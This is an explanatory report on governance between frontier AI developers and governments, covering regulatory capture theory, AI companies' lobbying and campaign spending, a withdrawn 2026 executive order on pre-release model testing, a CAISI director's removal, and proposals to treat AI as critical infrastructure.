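# Governing the relationship between frontier AI developers and governments: regulatory capture, state overreach, public accountability and open research

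## What can go wrong between AI developers and the governments that oversee them?

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, though a law may define the term by computing power, revenue or spending. There are few of them, and most are American. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are among the best known. Governments buy their products, test their models and sometimes restrict what the companies may do. The companies lobby and advise governments, and supply much of what officials know about the technology. The governance of frontier AI consists of the laws, agreements and institutions that manage this relationship. It can go wrong if companies steer the officials who should oversee them, or if officials use their powers against a company for bad reasons, and either can happen out of public view.

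### Why the two sides need each other

Developers hold the models, the data and many of the experts. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy analyst Dean Ball (2025) lists safety tasks for which only a developer could take primary responsibility. These include checking training data for security flaws, making a model hard to trick, watching its use for illicit requests, and giving it to a government or outside body to test before release. Officials can demand this work, but they need the company to do it.

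Governments have legal authority. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler called the power to coerce the one basic resource that the state does not share with even its mightiest citizens. Governments also have money to spend on contracts, and they hold classified information, including much of what a tester must know to judge whether a model would help someone build a nuclear weapon. Ball notes that rival developers who share safety information directly risk trouble under antitrust law, so they may need a go-between.

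Four bodies are often involved in dealings between AI developers and governments. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models. The UK government's AI Security Institute also tests them and publishes some of its results. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. METR, an American nonprofit, evaluates what frontier models can do and how dangerous they might be, but it has no power to compel anyone.

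### What capture is and why it happens

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry uses its influence to steer regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Stigler gave the idea its best-known form, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that his article never uses the phrase. He argued that an industry usually obtains the regulation it lives under, and that the rules are "designed and operated primarily for its benefit." *Regulatory Capture*, a review of the research by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó (2006), uses the term more neutrally, either widely, for the process by which special interests affect any kind of state intervention, or narrowly, for the process by which regulated monopolies come to manipulate the agencies that are supposed to control them.

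Stigler argued that industries want regulation because the state can do things for a firm that the firm cannot do for itself, above all keep competitors out. A licensing rule deters newcomers, whereas a cash subsidy attracts them and must then be shared with them. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, founded in 1938, had not allowed a single new trunk airline by the time Stigler wrote. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to 7,000 pounds of cargo if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one.

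It is harder to explain why a democracy tolerates this. Suppose a rule would cost five firms $200 million each and give 300 million people $5 each. The rule is worth having, since its benefits total $1.5 billion and its costs $1 billion. Yet each firm has 40 million times as much at stake as each citizen. A firm could reasonably spend tens of millions of dollars on lawyers and lobbyists to stop the rule, while a citizen would have too little to gain to justify spending an afternoon reading it.

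Differences in organization widen the gap. According to ProMarket (2021), an online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Stigler took from the economist Mancur Olson the idea that small groups are better at acting together. Five firms can meet in one room, while most of the 300 million people will leave the work to somebody else. Stigler argued that elections don't fix this because people vote rarely and on every issue at once. A politician who refuses favors to ten industries makes ten determined enemies and can't count on support from all the people who gained a few dollars.

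The theory's logic is good, but it predicts that industry will win more often than it does. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter collect cases in which the scattered public won. Congress passed the Superfund law on toxic waste in 1980 over the chemical industry's vehement objections, after the press had turned the contamination at Love Canal into a national scandal. They also cite the political scientist Gunnar Trumbull, whose case studies found that consumers organize much better than the theory predicts. Ball observes that technology companies have seldom lobbied in recent decades for rules to shut out competitors. Ball also expects a central AI regulator to face pressure from lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies whose work AI threatens.

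### The routes by which influence travels

Money is the most familiar way to influence regulators. It pays for lobbyists, campaign contributions and occasionally bribes, though Moss and Carpenter think that in the United States unspoken exchanges of favors are far more typical than illegal payments. A company that can afford years of litigation or a political campaign against an agency may also frighten a well-meaning regulator into backing off.

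The prospect of a job in industry can quietly influence regulators. The people qualified to regulate a technical industry are usually the people its companies want to hire, and an official who hopes for such a job has a reason not to antagonize those companies. *Both eyes open* (2023), a paper on private regulators for AI, adds that where being first to market is worth a great deal, the rewards a company can offer for an approval may outweigh any incentive the government can create to counter them.

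A company can also influence a regulator because it knows more, a gap economists call an information asymmetry. In *Law Proofing the Future*, the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson (2026) divides the regulator's ignorance into two parts. The first is technical, since an agency may lack people who understand machine learning, and the US government has a severe shortage of them. The second is knowledge of how users behave, how a firm tunes its systems after release and what it gives up when it chooses one safeguard over another. Even an agency with excellent engineers would lack this knowledge, while the firm's staff have it, often without having written it down. Hiring can fix the first problem (Ball says that the British and American AI institutes have, by most accounts, recruited able people), but it does much less about the second, so officials ask the company, which has an interest in the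 answer. A developer may describe its internal practice as "best practice", knowing that a smaller rival with a different design will struggle to comply.

Dickinson cites the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 as an example. Legislators rushed it through to head off a ballot initiative, relying partly on wording and advice from lobbyists and industry insiders. The law had vague definitions and convenient exceptions, but it also expanded users' rights, and Dickinson does not accuse anyone of bad faith.

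The last route is a shared outlook. Regulators who trained and work alongside an industry's engineers can come to see its problems as the industry does. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture, in which officials serve the industry's agenda because they believe it serves the public. *Both eyes open* predicts something similar in AI, where regulators and developers hire from the same pool and may fall into group-think about which risks are real.

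For frontier AI, information and outlook seem to be the most worrying routes to regulatory capture, because they require no corruption, leave little trace and are not covered by rules on gifts or lobbying. Any conclusion about whether AI companies have actually captured policy, by any route, depends a good deal on the standard of evidence.

### How to tell capture from influence

Plenty of people allege capture and few prove it. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, the collection of studies that their chapter on evidence and prevention concludes, the editors set out to raise the standard. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, ask three things of anyone who makes the charge:

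- a model of the public interest, stated clearly enough that someone could show it to be wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- deliberate action by the industry, effective enough that it plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Neither an industry's gain from a rule nor its motive for influencing regulators is enough to prove capture, though both are often treated as proof. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney argued that the commission's supervision was "almost entirely nominal" and that the commissioners would adopt the railroads' view in time. Writers have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only what one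 interested observer expected.

The evidence does not support some well-known claims of regulatory capture. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcasting band, and later writers blamed established stations that wanted to keep out competition. David Moss and Jonathan Decker found no sign that the stations had improperly pressed for the decision, which every major interest group, including listeners, had supported. The political scientist Nolan McCarty argues that a regulator of a very complicated industry may also look captured while doing its honest best, because it depends on the firms for information. Relying on those firms may still serve the public better than a ban or no rules.

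Carpenter and Moss accept that their test will miss real cases because it requires intent, and cultural capture in particular would be very hard to prove. The first requirement is also hard to apply because, as the legal scholar Engstrom (2013) points out, any charge of capture needs a conception of the public interest and a difficult guess about what policy would otherwise have been. In a short essay in ProMarket, Carpenter suggests judging policy against the statute, so that capture occurs when special interests bend policy away from what the legislature intended. That is sensible for an agency with a clear statute, but much of the governance of frontier AI still rests on voluntary commitments, which give an observer much less to measure against.

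Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter call it weak when it makes a regulation less useful than it should be but still better than nothing, and strong when the public would be better off without the regulation. In symbols, let B be a regulation's benefits, K its costs, C the damage from capture and η the smallest net benefit that makes the regulation worth having. Capture is strong if

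B − K − C < η

and weak if the left-hand side stays above η.

For the invented rule with η set at zero, B is $1.5 billion and K is $1 billion, so the rule does net good as long as the damage, C, is below $500 million. Suppose the five firms win an extra clause that keeps a promising rival off the market, and each citizen loses a benefit worth $1 as a result. C is then $300 million, the rule still does $200 million of net good, and the capture is weak. If each citizen loses $2 instead, C is $600 million and the country would be better off repealing the rule.

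But the firms may prefer to have no rule. If they get it scrapped, they save $1 billion and the public forgoes $1.5 billion. Carpenter and Moss call the weakening of regulation by organized firms "corrosive capture", and suspect that it is now more common than capture that creates barriers to newcomers. Dickinson, like Stigler's followers, takes the danger of capture as a reason to legislate less, but where the capture is corrosive, that gives the firms what they wanted.

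Carpenter and Moss think that weak capture is nearly everywhere but strong capture is rare. This is somewhat reassuring, but their evidence comes mostly from established American agencies, whereas the bodies that oversee frontier AI are only a few years old. The more independent American agencies, such as the Food and Drug Administration, had built up their own scientific expertise.

### When the state is the problem

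A government overreaches when it uses its power over a developer beyond its legal authority, out of proportion to the risk, or for an improper purpose such as punishing criticism. Stigler's article opens by calling the state a potential "resource or threat" to every industry, and research on capture has mostly examined how industries use the state as a resource. But politicians can also benefit from the threat. They can propose a costly rule to collect support from the companies that want it dropped, which economists call rent extraction. This works best on firms that have sunk money into assets they cannot easily move, such as the data centers in which frontier developers have invested heavily.

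Guarding against overreach doesn't require leniency toward companies, because an official with wide discretion and no public scrutiny can waive a test for a friendly developer as well as drag one out for a developer that has annoyed the president. Fear of such retaliation makes the information problem worse. Ball argues that companies will hesitate to share sensitive data that an aggressive regulator, or another agency that obtains it, might use against them.

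Outsiders need democratic accountability and open research to notice any of this. Democratic accountability is the ability of the public and its representatives to learn what officials decided, demand reasons and reverse the decision. Open research means published findings, testing by people who work for neither the developer nor the government, and open-weight models, whose trained numerical parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. In principle, open research gives the public a source of knowledge that neither side controls, although universities take money from both, as Carpenter warns, and the economist Luigi Zingales has argued that business interests can capture academic economists too.

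### Cures that make something else worse

A government that learns how a model could help someone make a pathogen should not publish the details, but secrecy can also hide a weak test or a verdict that officials softened after a call from the company. Most of the defenses that Moss and Carpenter credit with limiting regulatory capture (courts, journalists, public comment on draft rules) depend on outsiders being able to find out what an agency did. Open-weight models pose the opposite problem, because the openness that lets independent researchers examine a system without asking permission also lets malicious users remove its safeguards, often with very little computing power.

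Regulators who refuse to hire from the companies or meet their engineers protect their independence, but they know less about the technology and are easier to mislead. McCarty suggests giving regulators their own training and careers outside the industry, which is probably right but slow. Dividing the work among several agencies has a similar drawback. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort argued that separate regulators are harder to corrupt because each holds only part of the information, which makes collusion more expensive. But if the main problem is that nobody in government understands the technology, splitting a small pool of experts makes each agency more dependent on the firms. Outside groups with a formal role in oversight can provide some of the missing scrutiny if they have the expertise.

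Ball would hand much of the work of oversight to private bodies that developers trust more than they trust the state. Developers might well share more information as a result, but decisions about public safety would also be one step further from anyone voters can remove.

These trade-offs become clear in any particular arrangement when we ask who decides, who pays for the assessment, who can see the evidence and how soon, and who can reverse a wrong decision before the model has been in use for a year. The decision may rest with an agency, a private assessor, or a committee on which the companies hold most of the seats. An assessor who relies on a developer's fees has a reason to keep the developer happy.

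## How have AI companies influenced the rules written for them?

AI companies lobby officials, fund election campaigns, comment on draft rules and sometimes write the first draft of a policy. Lobbying reports and campaign filings record part of this activity, but much of it happens in private meetings, so researchers have to rely on accounts from people close to them.

### What policy experts saw in early 2024

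For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts. The experts were congressional staff, academics, grantmakers and think-tank researchers. Most were American, and none then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The researchers showed each expert a list of ways companies might influence policy and asked which ones mattered in AI.

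| Channel | Interviews naming it, out of 17 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose an "arms race" with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners, lobbying through trade associations |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university labs that need the companies' computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of a model's training data |
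| Status | 7 | Officials deferring to famous executives and engineers |
| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles and co-hosting media events |

Agenda-setting means influencing which questions officials discuss and which answers they treat as normal. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules it wrote for itself, and AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. Some interviewees feared legislators would take such promises as the starting point for regulation. A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to fight over technical details, and compared this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics.

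Interviewees also described people who had changed sides. Cédric O, a former senior French official known as a critic of the technology industry, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements.

Even so, most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy. They worried mainly about weak rules or no rules, and only three talked about companies using regulation against competitors. They also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they would have struggled with the first step of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, which is to state what the public interest is.

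The counts show which channels well-informed people had noticed, but not how much any channel changed the rules. The sample was small and not random, and nobody was yet enforcing rules for general-purpose AI. Only four interviewees thought donations and gifts were an important channel, though another correctly predicted that they would become one.

Wei and colleagues suggest more technical expertise in government and civil society, non-industry funding for researchers and auditors, disclosure of lobbying meetings, and stricter limits on the jobs officials can take after leaving government. They would also involve outside groups before a bill is drafted, because the first draft fixes much of what follows. Most of the experts doubted that disclosure would be enough. Many thought that no targeted measure would do much about cultural capture, in which officials come to share the industry's outlook.

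Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, take a harsher view. They listed 27 patterns of corporate capture and looked for them in 100 news articles about the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases. The most common kinds were claims that regulation stifles innovation, and violations or contentious readings of existing laws on, for example, privacy and copyright. The study is a useful catalog of pressure, but a claim that regulation stifles innovation is an argument that might be correct, and counting such claims cannot show that they changed a rule.

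### What companies put in writing

When a US federal agency proposes a rule, it generally has to invite written comments and consider them. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has argued that well-funded participants can gain control of this process by submitting more technical material than anyone else can handle, which she calls information capture. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of information capture in AI policy. They gathered 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten agencies, and had 2,664 comments after removing very short comments, mass mailings and supplementary attachments. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared types of commenter, controlling for comment length.

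Businesses cited fewer sources in their comments than every other kind of organization. Comments from universities contained 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses, comments from civil society groups 2.3 times as many, and comments from trade associations 1.7 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, so firms may be leaving the legal argument to the associations that represent them.

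The researchers had also expected businesses to cite their own work unusually often, as food companies do in public health consultations, but found no reliable difference. Just over half of the 779 commenters they examined cited themselves, and 38 of them, including universities and civil society groups as well as companies, produced 55% of all self-citations. Preprints, which had not been peer reviewed, made up 64% of businesses' self-citations, compared with 38.5% of universities'.

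This is decent evidence that AI companies are not overwhelming regulators with citations, but much weaker evidence that they lack an information advantage. The business category covers every kind of firm, and a report attached to a company's comment would not have counted. A frontier developer can also make an unsupported claim about its own model that no outsider can check, and an official may reasonably give that claim more weight than a dozen citations.

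Tran and colleagues could not measure whether the comments had any effect, because many of the proposals have not yet led to a rule. They cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

### Lobbying and election money

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia each spent more on federal lobbying between July and September 2026 than in any earlier quarter. Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, a total of $5.79 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight put the total at $7.5 million, up 61% from the same quarter of 2025. The companies use different accounting methods, so the figures are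 not exactly comparable.

These sums are not enormous by Washington standards, and the AI developers are catching up with older technology companies. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, as UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* notes, and Microsoft has spent at least $2 million in every quarter since 2021.

OpenAI lobbied officials on cybersecurity tests for frontier models, safety oversight and antitrust protection for companies that share information. Anthropic lobbied on children's online safety, export controls and who pays for data centers' electricity. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that lobbying filings don't show whether a company supported or opposed a given clause, and that the amount spent doesn't show that lobbying changed a decision. AI companies also tried and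 failed to get Congress to prohibit state regulation of AI, according to Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US*.

Far more money went into the November 2026 midterm elections, and it went to both sides of the debate over regulation. Leading the Future, a network of political committees, wants light federal regulation. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stricter rules. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported that Public First's political committee had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Anthropic's contribution was about seven times what it reported spending on federal lobbying in the first nine months of the year.

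NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and that 41 of its 48 candidates for Congress won, with two races still uncalled. Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. Its winning candidates included Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had designed two of the most sweeping state AI laws.

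The win rates don't show that Leading the Future spent its money better, because many of its candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway. Both networks also did most of their work in primaries. They spent $50.7 million there, and only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general elections, according to an analysis by The Intercept described in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

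The race that attracted the most attention was a Democratic primary in New York. One candidate, Alex Bores, had sponsored the state's RAISE Act, a bill requiring AI companies to publish safety plans and disclose major incidents. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) records that Bores was the first target Leading the Future announced. The network spent $8 million against Bores, who lost in June even though Public First had spent $15 million on his side. It is hard to say what either sum achieved.

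A campaign like this could still influence legislators outside the New York race if it persuades them that sponsoring an AI bill is politically dangerous. The November results probably weakened that threat. Leading the Future and its allies spent more than $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate who lost in heavily Republican South Carolina. They also spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and came out in favor of state AI regulation. Brockman had already dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores.

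Blocking a federal law is easier than passing one. A bill needs to pass the House, win 60 votes in the Senate and avoid a presidential veto, while its opponents only have to win at one of those points. NDTV Profit observes that access to a few lawmakers can therefore be very useful to a group that wants to block or dilute a bill, even if most voters disagree with the group. Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good.

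### The order Trump did not sign

On May 21, 2026, President Trump was due to sign an executive order on frontier models in front of the heads of the big technology companies. The order was partly a response to Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit security flaws in software. Under a voluntary scheme, companies would have given the government access to their most powerful models for up to 90 days before release, so that agencies could look for dangerous capabilities and fix vulnerabilities. The draft expressly ruled out a mandatory license.

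Officials had worked on the draft for weeks with considerable help from the industry, but the companies disagreed about it. OpenAI's lobbyist Chris Lehane broadly supported the order, while other companies wanted to cut the 90 days to 14, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, at first signaled that he could accept it. He began objecting late the night before the ceremony and phoned Trump the next morning without telling White House staff. Trump called off the signing a few hours before it was due, when some of the executives were already on their way.

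Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump* sets out Sacks's three objections and the officials' replies. He thought companies would be afraid to release a model without clearance, even though the order described the process as voluntary. He thought reviews could delay even small updates, to which officials answered that the order covered only new frontier models. He also warned that a later administration could use the system as a weapon. Officials replied that the order would not bind a later president, who could presumably write a harsher one.

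The last objection, about overreach, deserves to be taken seriously, but the government did not need this order to stop a release. In June it used export controls to block Anthropic's most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

Accounts differ on who else persuaded Trump. The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also called him before the decision. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* recounts that Musk denied it and that Meta said Zuckerberg spoke to the president only afterwards. Trump explained that he didn't like the text and "really thought that could have been a blocker" to an industry in which America leads China.

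Twelve days later, Trump signed a different order that asked for up to 30 days of access, according to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026). The companies that wanted 14 days did not get that, but they were much closer to it than they had been in May.

It seems fairly clear that one well-connected investor changed the timing of the policy, and the objections probably helped change its content. This would be corrosive capture, the weakening of regulation by industry, if the public needed the longer review, but nobody has shown that it did. Trump had also been hostile to AI regulation since his first day back in office, when he scrapped President Biden's order on the subject, so he probably didn't need much persuading.

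Zuckerberg's role in a later agreement is clearer, if the reports are right. On September 29, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta promised at the White House to adopt internal controls, board supervision and outside audits. According to Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Zuckerberg had pitched the agreement to Trump at a state dinner and then drafted it. Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign.

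Writing the text is about as much influence as a company can have over an accord. Whether Zuckerberg's draft harmed the public depends on what would have happened without it. If the alternative was no commitment at all, the draft may have been an improvement. But if the accord replaced a binding law, the companies avoided a legal duty and took on one that Trump described as morally binding.

### The removal of Collin Burns

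Keeping industry people out of government is an obvious defense against this sort of influence. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns as director of CAISI less than a week after he started. It asked him to resign after realizing he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*.

It is reasonable to object to such an appointment because the director of CAISI oversees tests of Anthropic's and its competitors' models, and may feel loyalty to former colleagues at Anthropic or still own shares in the company. But Anthropic was also in a dispute with the administration at the time, as NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* points out. An administration that wanted to punish Anthropic, or to keep anyone associated with it out of government, would have done the same thing.

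When a former AI company employee loses a government job, outsiders may not be able to tell whether the cause was a conflict-of-interest rule or a political blacklist. To find out, we would need to know how the White House treats other cases. A genuine rule would exist in writing before the appointment and apply equally to someone from OpenAI or Google, whereas a blacklist would exclude people from only one company. An ethics office would normally apply the rule, and would first consider milder measures, such as making the director sell any shares or stay out of decisions about Anthropic.

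Political exclusion seems the more likely explanation, based on the little that is public. The White House acted after Burns had started the job, and neither MeriTalk nor NDTV mentions a ruling by an ethics office. The same administration had also let Sacks, a venture capitalist, advise the president on AI. That comparison isn't conclusive, because someone who tests particular companies' products arguably needs to be more independent than a general adviser. Publishing the ethics review, if there was one, would largely settle the question.

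The removal hurt CAISI either way. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, took over and resigned after three months, so CAISI needed a third head by the summer. CAISI also lost someone who had worked inside a frontier developer. Wei and colleagues warn that limits on moving between industry and government must leave room for such expertise. One of their interviewees said that ethics offices often don't know enough about AI companies to judge what a particular job there involved.

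### Do large developers want rules that burden their rivals?

People who distrust the companies disagree about the companies' motives. Some think large developers support safety rules because the rules hurt smaller competitors more. For example, a mandatory safety assessment that cost $5 million would take 0.05% of the annual revenue of a company that makes $10 billion a year, but half the revenue of a startup that makes $10 million. Dickinson argues that laws written for a specific new technology tend to entrench incumbents in this way. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want to turn its existing practices into law for much the same reason.

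Regulation can protect large companies from smaller competitors, but whether it does depends on how legislators write the rule. If a law applies only to developers above a certain size, large companies bear a cost that startups escape. Another interviewee doubted that regulatory barriers matter much when a single training run can cost a billion dollars, because that expense already keeps most newcomers out.

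The theory also fits poorly with how most of the companies have behaved. If large developers wanted strict rules as a barrier, they should have welcomed the May order and the RAISE Act. Instead, several pressed for a shorter review, and people at the top of the industry paid for the campaign against Bores. Ball adds that large technology firms have often found ways to use existing regulations to their advantage.

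Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge make nearly the opposite accusation in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025). As Tran and colleagues summarize it, they argue that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that favor AI firms. A company that can present safety as an engineering problem its own engineers are already solving has a good argument for leaving the solution to them. This account fits the September accord better than the barrier theory does, but it doesn't fit Anthropic's donations to Public First, which supports candidates who want binding rules, or OpenAI's support for mandatory audits.

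The companies don't all want the same thing, and people within one company may disagree too. OpenAI's lobbyist supported the May order in the same year that its president was financing opponents of regulation. Anthropic may sincerely fear what its models could do, or expect stricter rules to hurt its competitors, or both. Its donations fit any of these explanations. Better evidence would be how it responds to rules that burden it more than its rivals, and what its lobbyists say in private, since Wei and colleagues report that many companies support regulation much less privately than publicly.

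The motives of a rule's supporters matter less than the debate about them suggests, because a rule that prevents the release of a dangerous model does so whether its supporters were worried about the danger or about a competitor. Accusations of regulatory capture can also be self-serving. A company that opposes a safety law can sound public-spirited by calling the law a gift to big business. A post on the forum LessWrong, *reverse regulatory capture*, uses that phrase for companies that complain of regulatory capture because they want no regulation.

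The barrier theory may fit trade policy better than safety law. By the summer of 2026, the administration was considering ways to restrict Chinese open-weight models, which compete with American developers' products. Sacks argued publicly that regulation should address security risks and not shield American companies from foreign competition. If those companies pressed for the restrictions and the security case proved weak, the restrictions would closely resemble the airline and trucking rules that Stigler described.

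### What would prove capture

The companies' influence on these rules is easy to find, but capture is harder to show. Judging the order's cut from 90 days to 30 first requires knowing how long a competent test takes, ideally from testers who recorded their estimate before the lobbying started. If a test takes two weeks, 30 days is plenty and the companies may have improved the order, but if it takes two months, the cut left the public less safe.

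The next step is to find out who caused the change. Dated drafts would show when each clause changed, and records of calls and meetings would show who had spoken to officials just before. The best evidence would be a company's proposed wording appearing in the final text with no public reason for adopting it. Officials might still have reached the same view independently, so it would help to know whether they rejected equally good suggestions from people with less money or access.

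Investigators should also count the requests that failed, because a list of successes alone would make AI companies look more powerful than they are. The companies did not get a federal ban on state AI laws or a 14-day review, for example. Both successes and failures are hard to list at present, because a company can name a bill in its federal lobbying report without disclosing which words it wanted to change.

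## What changes when AI is treated as critical infrastructure?

Critical infrastructure means the systems a country cannot do without, such as its power grid, water supply and payment networks. An American law of 2001 defines it as systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that losing them would have a debilitating impact on security, the economy, or public health or safety. Private companies own much of it. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) explains that the federal government has mostly tried to protect it by persuading the owners to cooperate and giving them a confidential place to do so. Frontier developers would join that system if AI received the same label, but some people want to tie them to the state much more closely.

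### Three claims about AI and infrastructure

People who link AI to critical infrastructure may mean that attackers will use AI against it, that AI now runs inside it, or that AI companies and their data centers have become infrastructure themselves. A hospital worried about AI-assisted hackers needs to fix its software faster, while one that uses a model to read scans needs a backup in case the model fails. Neither need justifies special protection for the model's developer. The argument for that protection is that so many services depend on a few developers that a failure at one would spread widely.

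*The Invisible Backbone* (2026), by the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls on the president to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector that includes models, data centers and chip factories. Banks have used AI to detect fraud for over a decade, energy companies use it to plan grid maintenance, and the Food and Drug Administration uses it to review drug applications. Only a handful of companies build the underlying models, so a flaw in one could affect many of these users.

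| Claim | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers may use AI against infrastructure | Executive order of June 2026 on AI and cybersecurity | Developers of the riskiest general-purpose models must report serious disruption of infrastructure | The AI Security Institute tests models' hacking ability, but no AI statute covers it |
| AI runs inside infrastructure | Voluntary guidance since 2024 | The AI Act classes AI safety components in power, water, gas, heating and road traffic as high-risk | General security duties on operators |
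| Data centers are infrastructure | No sector of their own | Cybersecurity duties under the NIS2 directive | Designated in September 2024 |
| Frontier models are infrastructure | No sector of their own | Not named | Not named |

The EU's duties for high-risk AI have not yet taken effect. When Britain designated data centers as critical infrastructure, it promised them government support in an emergency but imposed no legal duties. The government proposed such duties separately in a bill in November 2025.

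The American position is less clear than the table suggests. AI has no sector of its own, but one of the 16 official sectors is information technology, which includes software developers and service providers, so OpenAI and Anthropic arguably belong to it already. The administration's July 2025 AI strategy also declared data center construction a national security imperative and directed infrastructure operators to work AI into their daily operations, according to the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026).

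The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has proposed four conditions for designating a new critical infrastructure sector. The sector's members must perform a common function, a disruption must be debilitating, existing rules must fail to manage the risk, and the sector must benefit from the coordination that designation offers. Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks AI meets all four. The disruption condition seems harder to meet for models than for data centers, because many customers could switch to a rival's model within days, while nobody can replace a large data center that quickly. The benefit from coordination is also uncertain, because nobody has measured it well in the sectors already designated.

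### What an American designation brings

Each critical infrastructure sector has a lead agency, such as the Treasury for finance and the Department of Energy for power. Americans for Responsible Innovation would make CISA, which already leads several sectors, the lead agency for AI. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, predicts in CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that agencies will fight over the role, because the Commerce and Treasury departments have had more say over AI under Trump.

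Each sector has also had a council of companies and trade associations, which meets with a matching council of government agencies. Companies can get free help after a cyberattack, free security software and intelligence about current threats. They don't have to accept any of it, and designation alone doesn't require them to make their systems safer.

Treating AI as critical infrastructure can lead to obligations later. The Transportation Security Administration had the power to regulate pipelines but for years preferred voluntary standards. In 2021 a ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline disrupted gasoline supplies on the East Coast for nearly a week, and the agency then ordered operators to report cyber incidents and assess their risks. When the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency proposed which companies a 2022 law on incident reporting should cover, it drew on plans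 that voluntary industry councils had written. An industry that helps describe its own sector may therefore help decide who is regulated under rules drafted years later.

There is little evidence that the voluntary system makes infrastructure safer. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that only one lead agency, the Environmental Protection Agency, had procedures to track whether its efforts worked. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2013 study that found that fewer than half of the 16 sectors had a strong community of people working on infrastructure safety. These communities were strongest where companies had effective trade associations and each faced a specific threat. Frontier AI fits this description well, since it has a few rich companies that all fear the theft of their models. But these conditions also help an industry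 lobby, if Olson was right that small groups organize more easily than large ones.

### How confidentiality helps security and blocks scrutiny

Two separate laws allow secrecy, one for advisory groups and the other for information from companies. The Federal Advisory Committee Act normally requires groups that advise the government to announce their meetings, open them to the public, keep public records and balance their membership, but the secretary of homeland security can exempt a group from these requirements. The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 shields what companies voluntarily tell the Department of Homeland Security about their weaknesses from public-records requests, lawsuits and regulatory action.

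Suppose a developer finds that an intruder has reached the servers that hold its best model's weights. Its lawyers would normally advise it to keep quiet, since a report could reach a journalist, a regulator or an investor who wants to sue. Under the 2002 law, it can send the department a protected report. Officials compare the report with classified intelligence and recognize a foreign group's methods. They then call in security staff from rival developers, and they meet in private because publishing the details before the vulnerability is fixed would help other thieves. The staff learn what to look for and fix the same vulnerability in their own systems that week.

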